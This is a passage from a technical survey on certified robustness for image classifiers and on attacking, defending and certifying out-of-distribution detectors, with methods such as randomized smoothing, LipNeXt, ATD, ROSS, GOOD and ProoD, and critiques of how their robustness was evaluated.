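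The saving comes with a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over inputs rather than for every input. At most 5% of all future inputs will be approved pictures whose label an attack can change. The share can be higher among approved pictures alone. At radius 0.5 with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the threshold approved 29% of pictures, so the guarantee allows up to 17% of those approvals to be wrong. The measured error was 0.26% of all inputs, well below the 5% limit. That limit may not hold within each class, and the guarantee does not hold if the attacker can choose which clean pictures to start from.

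Larger radii quickly become impossible to calibrate. To allow for attacks, the method lowers the 5% rate to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.05)-r/\sigma)$, which at $\sigma=0.5$ is 0.41% for radius 0.5 and 0.083% for radius 0.75. The lowest rate that can be calibrated with $n$ pictures is $1/(n+1)$, so the two radii need about 245 and 1,200 pictures. The basic method therefore has no result at 0.75, but a version that draws thousands of noisy copies of each calibration picture did reach that radius.

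At radius 0.25, the ResNet-50's certified accuracy fell from 53.6% with full smoothing to 41.7% with the threshold. At radius 0.5, it fell from 47.6% to 28.0%. An operator can recover the lost coverage by running the full certificate on every picture the threshold rejects, which took 829 passes on average at radius 0.14. The pictures the threshold accepts still have only the average guarantee.

### Certificates that depend on an estimate

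In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) compute a certificate without noisy copies. A pretrained encoder turns the picture into features, and each class is modelled as a Gaussian over those features. The classifier picks the class with the best score, based on Mahalanobis distance. A formula gives how far the features can move before another class wins. Dividing that distance by the encoder's local Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that the encoder can stretch a small change to this picture, gives a radius for the picture.

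Suppose two equally common classes have feature clouds of the same round shape, centred at 0 and 4, and a picture's feature is at 1. The boundary is at 2, so the feature can move by 1 before reaching it. If $L=2$, the picture's certified radius is 0.5.

Nobody has proven a value of $L$ for these encoders, so the method estimates it with CLEVER, which samples gradients near the picture and extrapolates to estimate the largest gradient norm. The radius for each picture is therefore also an estimate and is not proven. If the true constant in the example were 4, the radius would be only 0.25, and the claimed radius of 0.5 could be wrong.

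For features that only approximately follow the Gaussian clouds, the paper gives a population-level guarantee. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how much they differ, is at most $\kappa$, certified accuracy drops by at most $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$ from its value for exactly Gaussian clouds. A divergence of 0.02 could lower certified accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. This mismatch is less worrying than the estimated $L$, because the formula for the features follows from the scoring rule and holds wherever the features lie.

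The method reached 78.2% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and 45.7% on ImageNet at radius 1.0. It took 2.7 minutes per ImageNet image, which is much faster than diffusion denoised smoothing (25.6 minutes) but only slightly faster than ordinary smoothing (3.0 minutes).

The Laplace-bridged method of Lin and colleagues is further from a proof. It treats the feature layers as linear around the picture and computes how Gaussian noise would spread the logits. It then replaces the result with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of class probabilities. It draws 100,000 samples from this distribution instead of running the network on 100,000 noisy pictures. It counts how often the predicted class leads and puts that count into the usual Clopper–Pearson bound and radius formula. This took 0.7 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost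 computer, it was up to 494 times as fast as ordinary smoothing.

Lin and colleagues say their method preserves the guarantee, but their confidence bound covers only the samples from the Dirichlet distribution, while the smoothing theorem depends on the network's actual vote under noise. Their results suggest that the two can differ widely. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, ordinary smoothing at $\sigma=0.5$ certified 0.8% of pictures at radius 0.5, while their method reported 81.1%. That radius requires the leading class to win at least 84% of noisy copies, and with 100,000 copies the sampling error is far too small to explain the difference.

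The approximation assumes small disturbances, but smoothing noise is not small. Lin and colleagues bound the error of the Dirichlet step when the logits vary little but do not subtract any error from the radius, so their radii are fast estimates and should not count as certificates. Running ordinary smoothing on a few hundred of the same images would reveal a gap this large.

### Choosing the noise for each picture

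Sun and colleagues let a network choose the noise level $\sigma$ for each image, and keep the smoothing theorem valid by certifying that choice too. One smoothed network, which has a fixed noise level of its own, picks $\sigma$ from a short list and certifies that the pick stays the same within some radius. A second smoothed network classifies the image using that $\sigma$ and certifies the label. Both certificates hold within the smaller of the two radii, so if the choice of $\sigma$ is certified to 0.9 and the label to 1.2, the final radius is 0.9.

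The guarantee still holds for each input. The two failure probabilities add up, so each stage uses $\alpha/2$. The method is slower than ordinary smoothing, at 22.58 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture compared with 14.07. In return, one system can cover both small and large radii, as these certified accuracies on ImageNet show:

| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
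|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen per picture | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

A fixed noise level of $\sigma = 0.5$ is better at every radius up to 1.5 than the system that sets the noise for each picture, even though only the per-picture system has a fine-tuned classifier. Sun and colleagues report gains of 8.6% to 17.1% for ImageNet, but these are relative improvements over an earlier method that also varies the noise. Fixing $\sigma$ is the better choice when the attack size is known in advance.

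### LipNeXt and certificates without sampling

LipNeXt gives a deterministic certificate, with no failure probability, from a single forward pass. If the gap between the two largest logits is $m$, and a perturbation of length $d$ changes that gap by at most $Kd$, then no perturbation shorter than $m/K$ can change the label. For example, when $m = 3$ and $K = 2$, the certified radius is 1.5.

It is hard to find a small $K$ that is still correct. The standard bound is the product of each layer's largest stretch, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave the input unchanged, so $K=1$ is correct, but the bound gives $2\times2=4$, which would cut the certified radius to a quarter.

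Hu and colleagues avoid this waste by building the network from operations that never stretch distances. Orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect, mix the features at each position. The network combines information from neighbouring positions by shifting some features sideways or up and down. They prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if it is such a shift, possibly with the sign reversed. Training updates the orthogonal matrices directly, using an approximation that takes little compute, and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data. This made it practical to train networks with up to 2 billion parameters.

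Here are certified accuracies on ImageNet at matching radii. A dash means that no figure is available.

| System | Guarantee | Passes per picture | Radius 0.14 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | Each input, deterministic | 1 | 41.2% | 22.4% |
| ResNet-50, proxy threshold | Average over inputs | 51 | 48.5% | – |
| ResNet-50, smoothing | Each input, with failure probability | 2,000 or 100,000 | 56.1% | 37% |
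| BEiT-large, diffusion smoothing | Each input, with failure probability | 10,000 | – | 54.3% |

LipNeXt's certified accuracy is about 15 points below that of a smoothed ResNet-50 at both radii, although LipNeXt has roughly 80 times as many parameters. Its two figures come from separate models, each trained for its own radius, with ordinary accuracies of 57.0% and 41.0%. At radius 1.0, LipNeXt is well ahead of an earlier network of the same kind, which reached 14.2%. At radius 0.14, an earlier design trained with extra generated images had already reached 40.7%.

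The gap in certified accuracy between LipNeXt and smoothing is smaller on CIFAR-10. With generated training pictures, LipNeXt reached 68.6% at radius 0.28. At the slightly easier radius of 0.25, MACER reached 71% and SmoothAdv with extra data reached 81%. LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy of 92.7% is higher than that of the smoothed classifiers. A system that must certify every picture as it arrives may have to accept LipNeXt's lower certified accuracy, because the thousands of passes that smoothing needs would take too long.

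Rounding can affect these certificates too, because the proof requires exactly orthogonal matrices and a computer stores them only approximately. A 32-block LipNeXt applies three such matrices per block, 96 in all. If each stretched distances by 0.1%, the whole network could stretch them by 10%, and the radii it can guarantee would be 9% smaller than the reported ones.

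## Defending a detector against adversarial inputs

A certificate for the class label does not protect the detector, because an attacker can change the detection score without changing the label. That score determines whether anyone uses the label.

### Two attacks on one score

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, describe both ways to fool a detector with the example of a system that reads traffic signs. An attacker can alter a picture of a mailbox so that the detector accepts it, and the classifier then calls it a stop sign. Or the attacker can alter a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it and the system fails to act on it. If $s$ is the detection score and no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the two attacks look for

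$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} s(x+\delta)\ \text{ for an OOD input},\qquad \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} s(x+\delta)\ \text{ for an ID input}.$$

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises or lowers the score, and cuts any change larger than $\epsilon$ back to $\epsilon$. PGD needs gradients, so the attacker must know the network's weights (a white-box attack).

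Attacks that alter both ID and OOD images are much harder to withstand than attacks on only one kind. Suppose an ID image scores 0.9, an OOD image scores 0.5, and an attack can move any score by 0.3. If the attack only raises the OOD score to 0.8 or only lowers the ID score to 0.6, the ID image still scores higher. If it does both, the OOD image scores higher. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues report results for attacks on ID images, OOD images and both in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), but they consider one-sided attacks more reasonable in practice.

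Attacks on the classifier are a poor test of the detector. OSAD is a defence that adds denoising layers to the network, and its developers had tested it only with attacks on classification. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that such an attack left its detection AUROC at 81.3%, while an attack on the detection score lowered it to 54.4%. Detectors also do not reliably flag attacks on the classifier. When Chen and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images by up to 1/255 to change their predicted labels, none of the nine detectors tested flagged more than 13% of the altered images.

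### How far undefended detectors fall

Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon = 8/255$. Its Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 99.5% on unaltered images. The AUROC fell to 49.5% when they attacked the OOD images, to 13.6% when they attacked the ID images, and to 0.0% when they attacked both, which means that the last attack reversed the ranking of ID and OOD images.

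Newer scores are no safer. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) attacked a ResNet-18 at the same limit. When they raised the scores of OOD images, AUROC fell to 3.76% for MSP, 3.24% for energy, 3.51% for GEN and 5.62% for ODIN. Even at a limit of 2/255, AUROC for MSP fell to 57.8%.

A detector can also appear robust because its developers attacked only ID inputs or only OOD inputs. PRO, a recent method that searches around each image for a lower score, had an AUROC of 56.0% with GEN when the attack lowered ID scores, but 10.5% when the attack raised OOD scores.

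### Training on altered outliers

Adversarial training alters images to fool the network as it learns, and trains it on those altered images. If the training set contains only known classes, the network is not trained on altered outliers, which are images from outside those classes. ACET, ALOE and ATOM therefore add altered outliers to ordinary training.

**ACET** uses noise images as outliers. Hein and colleagues blurred random pixels and shuffled training images, then searched around each resulting image $Z$ for the point where the network was most confident. The training loss adds this worst case to the classification loss:

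$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Z\Big[\max_{\|u-Z\|_\infty\le 0.3}\ \max_k \log p_k(u)\Big].$$

ACET searches for alterations to noise images that raise the network's confidence, then trains the network to give the altered images low confidence. Without this search, a CIFAR-10 network trained on noise images gave them only 10% confidence but gave altered versions 98.5%. With ACET, confidence on altered noise was 11.2% and AUROC was 99.9%. ACET changed test error by less than half a percentage point on each of the four datasets. But training on noise did little to help the network detect unfamiliar photographs that resemble the training data. AUROC on unaltered CIFAR-100 images was 85.6% with ordinary training and 85.2% with ACET.

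**ALOE** uses photographs from Tiny Images and attacks both sides. It takes the outlier exposure loss and replaces each image with its worst nearby version:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} -\tfrac1K\sum_k\log p_k(x'+\delta)\Big].$$

Chen and colleagues attacked both ID and OOD images at test time with $\epsilon = 1/255$. AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.5% to 25.1% with ordinary outlier exposure and from 98.3% to 91.3% with ALOE. A variant that perturbed only the ID images in training reached 78.4% under attack, so perturbing the outliers matters too. ALOE lowered clean accuracy from 94.1% to 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.3% to 71.6% on CIFAR-100.

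In **ATOM**, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) train an extra class on altered outliers but leave the ID images unaltered. The method defends only against OOD inputs altered to pass as ID. They also select outliers that are hard for the network to detect, which they call outlier mining. Before each pass through the CIFAR-10 training data, they draw 400,000 outliers and sort them by the extra class's probability, lowest first. They skip the first 50,000 and train on the next 100,000. Under attack, mining lowered FPR95 by 23.8 points compared with random outliers. They report that ATOM preserves accuracy on the known classes.

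*RODEO* (2025) supports the idea behind mining. It found that outliers close to the training data help adversarial training much more than distant ones, provided the close ones are varied and clearly belong to no known class.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested ALOE and ATOM at the larger limit of 8/255, along with their own defence, ATD. ATD starts from a classifier that already resists attacks and trains a second network to separate ID features from outlier features. It alters the real images on both sides during training, and a generator supplies further artificial outlier features. These are AUROCs on CIFAR-10:

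| Defence | No attack | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training without outliers, MSP | 73.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 17.4% |
| ALOE, MSP | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

ATOM's 15.6% is to be expected, because the method never alters ID images. The 44.7% is more damaging, because it measures performance against the attack that ATOM is meant to stop, for which its developers had reported 88.9%. The test sets differed in part, and the attacks may have differed in strength. The table also shows that detection without an attack worsens as the perturbation limit used in training grows. ALOE's AUROC without an attack was 98.3% when its developers trained it for 1/255 and 84.3% when Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained it for 8/255, although the latter group also used a different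 outlier set, photographs of food.

### ROSS: a median score with a bonus for stability

ROSS, the method of Stoica and colleagues, needs no retraining. It works with any score that is higher for ID inputs:

1. Make 25 copies of the input and add Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ to each.
2. Compute the ordinary detection score of every copy.
3. Take the median of the 25 scores, $m$.
4. Compute the median absolute deviation, $d$, which is the median distance of the scores from $m$.
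5. Compare $m$ with a threshold $\tau$, set in advance so that 95% of held-out ID images have a median above it.
6. If $m$ is below $\tau$, return $m$. Otherwise return $\tau + (m-\tau)(1+\lambda/d)$, with $\lambda = 0.05$.

The median and the median absolute deviation resist outliers. The scores 0.88, 0.90, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.20 have a median of 0.90 and a median absolute deviation of 0.01, so the 0.20 has almost no influence. If a detector scores enough noisy copies of an input, the median score can also be certified against bounded adversarial changes to that input.

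Suppose $\tau = 0.6$. An image with $m=0.9$ and $d=0.01$ gets a final score of $0.6+0.3\times6=2.4$, and one with the same median but $d=0.1$ gets $0.6+0.3\times1.5=1.05$. An image with $m=0.5$ keeps its score of 0.5 no matter how stable that score is. Stoica and colleagues withhold the bonus below $\tau$ because some far-OOD images have low but very stable scores.

These are AUROCs under attacks with a perturbation size of 8/255. The attacks lower the scores of in-distribution (ID) images or raise those of out-of-distribution (OOD) images. fDBD scores an image based on its estimated distance to the classifier's decision boundaries.

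| Score | CIFAR-10, lowered | CIFAR-10, raised | CIFAR-100, lowered | CIFAR-100, raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 27.9% | 3.8% | 18.5% | 5.7% |
| MSP with ROSS | 52.3% | 52.7% | 38.0% | 37.5% |
| fDBD | 35.5% | 17.9% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| fDBD with ROSS | 59.1% | 58.8% | 42.6% | 44.7% |

When the attack raised scores, ROSS improved MSP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 3.76%, a nearly reversed ranking, to 52.65%, which is roughly chance. FPR95 in the same test was 89.8%, compared with 95% for random scores. On CIFAR-100, every version of ROSS stayed below chance at this perturbation limit. ROSS is more useful against weaker attacks. At 2/255, MSP with ROSS had an AUROC of 77.7% on CIFAR-10, whether the attack raised or lowered scores.

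The noise also makes detection worse when there is no attack. On CIFAR-10, MSP with ROSS then averaged 84.2%, about 5.6 points below the 89.8% average in the OpenOOD results for ordinary MSP on the same architecture and the same six kinds of test set. With GEN as the base score, AUROC without an attack fell from 91.2% at $\sigma = 0.025$ to 84.7% at 0.1 and 58.8% at 0.25. Stoica and colleagues call the loss at 0.1 minimal, which understates a drop of more than six points. The added computation is a smaller concern. A graphics card can process the 25 copies together, and the time per image rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds.

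The stability bonus's contribution is less clear. ROSS assumes that scores vary less around ID images than around OOD ones. Stability alone had an AUROC of 70.5% on CIFAR-10 with GEN, but 34.4% on CIFAR-100 and 38.4% on ImageNet, on both of which the OOD images were usually more stable. On ImageNet, the full method reached 84.21%, compared with 84.18% for the median alone.

The bonus also never moves an image across $\tau$, because the final score is at least $\tau$ exactly when the median is. An operator who sets the threshold to accept 95% of ID images would therefore accept the same images using the median alone, and an attacker needs only to raise the median. The bonus can help only at stricter thresholds.

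### How randomness can hide a weakness

The attacks in the table target the ordinary score, not the final ROSS score. An adaptive attack is designed against the whole defence. For a random defence, the standard approach is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws before each step.

Stoica and colleagues ran an EOT attack on ROSS on CIFAR-10, with five noisy copies and $\epsilon = 4/255$. The attack did less damage than the plain attack on the ordinary score, leaving AUROC about 3 points higher and FPR95 about 7 points lower. They argue that gradients of the ordinary score are more precise, and cite earlier work in which EOT helped only at noise levels of 0.5 or more. They also found that black-box attacks, which don't use the network's weights, could not reliably degrade ROSS at perturbation limits up to 8/255.

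The EOT result is weak evidence of robustness. An attacker who knows the whole defence can always use the plain attack's perturbation, so the best adaptive attack cannot be weaker than the plain one. If an adaptive attack does worse, it has failed to find the best perturbation. A median is also hard to attack directly, because its gradient comes only from the copy with the middle value.

Averaging over too few noisy copies can make an attack fail and the defence look much stronger than it is. Suppose raising a pixel's value increases the score by 0.1 per unit on average, but the slope varies between copies with a standard deviation of 1. The average of five copies has the right sign with probability $\Phi(0.1\sqrt5)\approx 59\%$, so the attacker moves that pixel almost at random. With 400 copies, the probability is $\Phi(2)\approx98\%$.

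*Stochastic Security* (2020) proposes judging a randomised defence by its average output, which is deterministic, and counting an attack as successful only after enough random draws to estimate that average accurately. Earlier tests typically used only 10 to 30 draws. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) cites evidence that randomised defences work against attackers with limited access but fail against those with full access. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that adding randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason to add it.

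An attacker may also be able to try again. If a randomized detector accepts an altered image 10% of the time and draws fresh noise for each attempt, at least one of 20 attempts succeeds with probability $1-0.9^{20}\approx88\%$.

### The sharpness-aware geometric defence

In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) returned to adversarial training but did not use outliers. Their network maps each image onto a sphere and into hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits hierarchies of classes. The detector then uses a nearest-neighbour score.

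They argue that altered images make the training loss rugged, so that a small change in the weights can raise it sharply. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for flatter solutions. In its simplest form, it minimises

$$\max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho}\mathcal L(\theta+v),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $v$ for a small change to them. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.1 that rises to 0.9 within distance $\rho$, and another has a loss of 0.2 that rises only to 0.3. Ordinary training prefers the first and sharpness-aware training the second.

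On CIFAR-10, the defence had an AUROC of 95.8% without an attack. Its average AUROC across that case and five attacks at 8/255 was 94.8%, compared with 87.4% for ATD. Most of the benefit came from adversarial training. Removing it lowered the average AUROC to 80.4%, whereas removing only the sharpness step lowered it to 94.5% and raised the average FPR95 from 27.7% to 32.4%.

The CIFAR-100 results raise doubts about how strong the attacks were. AUROC was slightly higher under four of the five attacks than on unaltered images, including PGD (88.1% compared with 87.3%). The attacks came from a general toolbox for fooling classifiers, and Li, Chang and Chen describe no attack on the nearest-neighbour distance that their detector uses. Their PGD attack also left ATD with an AUROC of 79.6% on CIFAR-10, while ATD's developers had reduced it to 69.3%.

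Under stronger attacks on CIFAR-10, AUROC stayed at 94.5% after 1,000 steps of "adaptive PGD" and 93.0% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks. But adaptive PGD adapts its step size, not its target, so these tests still don't include an attack on the defence's own score. The defence may be robust, but only such an attack could show that.

### Making a robustness test convincing

The tests of ATD are a better example to follow. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the detection score itself, in each direction and in both together. They increased the number of PGD steps until AUROC stopped falling, which took about 50 steps for ATD but only 10 for two other defences, and then used 100. AutoAttack lowered AUROC only from 69.3% to 68.8%. They also attacked other detectors and tested ATD on the resulting images, where its AUROC never fell below 86.5%. If these images had lowered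 AUROC more than the direct attack did, it would have meant that the direct attack's gradients were faulty.

Raising the perturbation limit $\epsilon$ gives a similar check. Once $\epsilon$ is large enough to turn any image into any other, an attacker can replace every OOD image with an in-distribution one. If the detector still appears to work, the attack used to test it is broken.

A convincing test of ROSS would use all 25 copies at 8/255 and average gradients over hundreds of noise draws, adding draws until the result stopped changing. Because the median gives poor gradients, the attacker could instead raise the average score of the noisy copies, then measure success on the real ROSS score with fresh noise. For each image, the tester should keep the plain or adaptive perturbation, whichever does more damage. The results should include the share of altered OOD images accepted at the threshold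 the operator will use, since an attacker needs to pass only that threshold.

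## Certifying the detector

A certificate for a detector bounds how far any attack could move the detection score. Computing this bound for every OOD image in a test set gives a guaranteed AUROC.

### Worst-case, adversarial and guaranteed AUROC

For a detection score $s$, the worst-case AUROC is the probability that a random ID input $x$ outscores a random OOD input $z$ after an attacker has changed $z$ in the most harmful way permitted:

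$$P\Big[s(x) > \max_{\|z'-z\|\le\epsilon} s(z')\Big].$$

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, but researchers can bracket it. An attack finds one perturbed input with a high score, so the maximum is at least that high. Using the attack's score in the formula gives the adversarial AUROC, which may be too optimistic. A proof supplies a ceiling on the score of every permitted $z'$, and using the ceiling gives the guaranteed AUROC, which may be too pessimistic. The order is therefore

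$$\text{guaranteed} \le \text{worst-case} \le \text{adversarial} \le \text{ordinary AUROC}.$$

Suppose four ID images score 0.98, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and one OOD image scores 0.30. An attack raises the OOD score to 0.70, the best possible attack would raise it to 0.85, and the proof rules out only scores above 0.95. The ordinary AUROC is 100%, the adversarial 75%, the worst-case 50% and the guaranteed 25%.

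A detector without any proof has a guaranteed AUROC of 0%, because the only known upper bound on its confidence is 1. This does not mean the detector is weak. A more useful reference point is 50%, because random scores that ignore the input have that AUROC under every attack. If a detector's guarantee is below 50%, an attacker may be able to make it worse than random scoring.

AUROC normally counts a tie as half a success. A detector that gave every ID input a confidence of exactly 1 would therefore have a guaranteed AUROC of 50%, even if nothing were proved about any OOD input. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) proposes counting ties as failures.

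### CCU: low confidence around noise

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, gave the first certificates of low confidence in a whole neighbourhood of an OOD input. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), fits one mixture of Gaussians to the training images and another to a set of outliers. It then blends the classifier's output with an even spread over the $K$ classes, weighting each by its density:

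$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x,\text{ID})\,p(x\mid\text{ID}) + \frac1K\,p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID}) + p(x\mid\text{OOD})}.$$

The blend never changes the predicted label, but it pulls the confidence towards $1/K$ wherever the OOD density dominates.

The certificate assumes the worst about the classifier, a confidence of 1, and bounds only the ratio of the densities. Within a distance $R$ of a point, an ID Gaussian is highest if the point moves $R$ closer to its centre, and an OOD Gaussian is lowest if the point moves $R$ further away. If $b$ is the ratio of these two extremes, summed over the Gaussians in each mixture, no point in the ball has a confidence above

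$$\frac{1+Kb}{K(1+b)}.$$

In an example with ten classes and one input coordinate, the ID and OOD Gaussians are both centred at 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 respectively. The confidence is at most 10.0% at $x=5$. For the whole interval from 4 to 6, $b=0.060$ and the confidence is at most 15%. Meinke and Hein keep every OOD Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest ID one, so the OOD density falls more slowly than the ID density and the confidence tends to $1/K$ far from the data.

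They tested this on 200 images of uniform noise. Around each image they found the largest ball in which a CIFAR-10 classifier with CCU provably stays at or below 11% confidence, then attacked other detectors inside the same balls. Outlier exposure's AUROC fell from 98.8% on plain noise to 0.0% on the attacked noise, while CCU's was 100% on both. ACET, which trains on altered outliers, reached 99.9% under attack but had no provable guarantee.

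The certificates do not extend to realistic OOD images, because Gaussian mixtures are too crude to separate one kind of photograph from another. CCU also measures distance relative to the spread of the training data, so a ball that contains every image within an ℓ∞ limit has to be enormous in thousands of dimensions. When Bitterwolf and colleagues converted the certificates to ℓ∞, the upper bounds on confidence exceeded the highest confidence on any ID test image, even for uniform noise.

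### GOOD: pushing intervals through the network

Bitterwolf and colleagues' own method, Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection (GOOD), uses interval bound propagation. This technique replaces every number in the network with a range. If a layer's inputs lie between $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$, its outputs lie between

$$\underline{h} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_+\underline{x} + W_-\overline{x} + b\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \overline{h} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_+\overline{x} + W_-\underline{x} + b\big),$$

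where $W_+$ contains the positive weights and $W_-$ the negative ones. To find the upper limit, a positive weight takes its input's highest value and a negative weight takes its input's lowest.

Suppose a network receives $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. Then $x_1$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and $x_2$ lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The hidden unit $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2)$ therefore lies between $1.0-0.4=0.6$ and $1.4-0.2=1.2$, and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ lies between 0.7 and 1.1. For the output $g = h_1 - h_2$, these ranges give a lower bound of $0.6-1.1=-0.5$ and an upper bound of $1.2-0.7=0.5$.

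These bounds are valid but loose. Both units stay on throughout, so $g$ equals $x_1 - 2x_2$ and varies only between −0.3 and 0.3. The method combines the highest value of $h_1$, which needs $x_1 = 0.7$, with the lowest value of $h_2$, which needs $x_1 = 0.5$, and no input satisfies both. If $g$ is the logit gap between two classes, the method proves that the first class's probability is at most 62%, although no attack can raise it above 57%. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, so the method works best on shallow networks trained to keep the ranges narrow.

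To bound the confidence, GOOD computes a ceiling $u_{kl}$ on the difference between every pair of logits. No perturbed input can then have a confidence above

$$\max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l} e^{-u_{kl}}}.$$

With ten classes, an upper bound of 0.5 on every difference between two classes' logits limits confidence to 15%, while a bound of 5 limits it only to 94%. To lower these bounds, training adds a penalty of $\log(m^2/2 + 1)$ for each outlier, where $m$ is the largest $u_{kl}$. The logarithm keeps the penalty manageable early in training, when the bounds can be orders of magnitude larger than the ordinary loss.

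The version called GOOD100 penalises every outlier in this way. That backfires on CIFAR-10, because the outliers include some pictures of known classes, and the network can satisfy the penalty only by lowering its confidence on ID images too. GOOD80 demands a worst-case guarantee only for the easiest 80% of each batch of outliers. These are AUROCs for a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set and a perturbation limit of 0.01 per pixel value, or about 2.6/255:

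| Method | Ordinary | Adversarial | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GOOD80 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD100 | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

GOOD80 is provably more robust than outlier exposure, because its guaranteed AUROC of 42.3% exceeds the 11.0% to which an attack reduced outlier exposure. Only GOOD100 is provably better than random guessing, but achieving this lowers its ordinary AUROC by more than 20 points. The guarantees are much stronger when the known and OOD images are clearly different. With house numbers as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, GOOD100 had a guaranteed AUROC of 98.1% at the larger perturbation limit of 0.03.

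Certifying low confidence on outliers reduces accuracy less than certifying labels. GOOD80 classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas Bitterwolf and colleagues cite 71.2% for a network trained with interval bounds to keep its labels stable under perturbations of up to 2/255. GOOD needs narrow bounds only around outliers, so the network can remain sensitive to the details that distinguish the known classes.

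### ProoD: a small certified network beside a large one

GOOD's accuracy is still low for CIFAR-10, because one network has to be both certifiable and accurate. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, split the work between two networks. Their method, ProoD, pairs an ordinary classifier with a small discriminator that estimates $P(\text{ID}\mid x)$, the probability that the input is in-distribution:

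$$P(y\mid x) = P(y\mid x,\text{ID})\,P(\text{ID}\mid x) + \frac1K\big(1-P(\text{ID}\mid x)\big).$$

The classifier's probability $P(y\mid x,\text{ID})$ is at most 1, which gives

$$P(y\mid x) \le \frac{K-1}{K}\,P(\text{ID}\mid x) + \frac1K.$$

The upper bound on confidence depends only on the discriminator, so the classifier can have any architecture. With $K=10$ classes, if interval bounds prove that $P(\text{ID}\mid x)$ is at most 0.2 for every permitted perturbation, the confidence is at most $0.9\times0.2+0.1 = 0.28$.

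The discriminator has five layers and a single output $g$, with $P(\text{ID}\mid x) = 1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$. It therefore needs one interval bound per image instead of one for each pair of classes. Its training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{ID}}\big[\log(1+e^{-g(x)})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{outliers}}\big[\log(1+e^{\overline{g}(z)})\big],$$

where $\overline{g}(z)$ is the interval bound on $g$ over all perturbations of the outlier $z$. Meinke and colleagues then freeze the discriminator and train the classifier by applying outlier exposure to the combined output. The two networks back each other up. The classifier already gives low confidence on most unaltered OOD images, and when an attack defeats it, the discriminator limits the damage.

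The training loss gives ID images and outliers equal weight, which makes the discriminator underestimate the probability that an input is ID in ordinary use. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant $\Delta$ to $g$, which multiplies the odds that an input is ID by $e^{\Delta}$. For CIFAR-10 they chose $\Delta=3$, a factor of about 20. The correction loosens the certificate. An upper bound of 0.2 on $P(\text{ID}\mid x)$ becomes 0.83, and the proved limit on the confidence rises from 28% to 85%.

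These are their results for CIFAR-10 classifiers with house numbers as the OOD set, again with a limit of 0.01:

| Method | Accuracy | Ordinary AUROC | Adversarial AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | 93.4% | 99.3% | 4.6% | 0% |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 94.4% | 24.1% | 0% |
| GOOD80 | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
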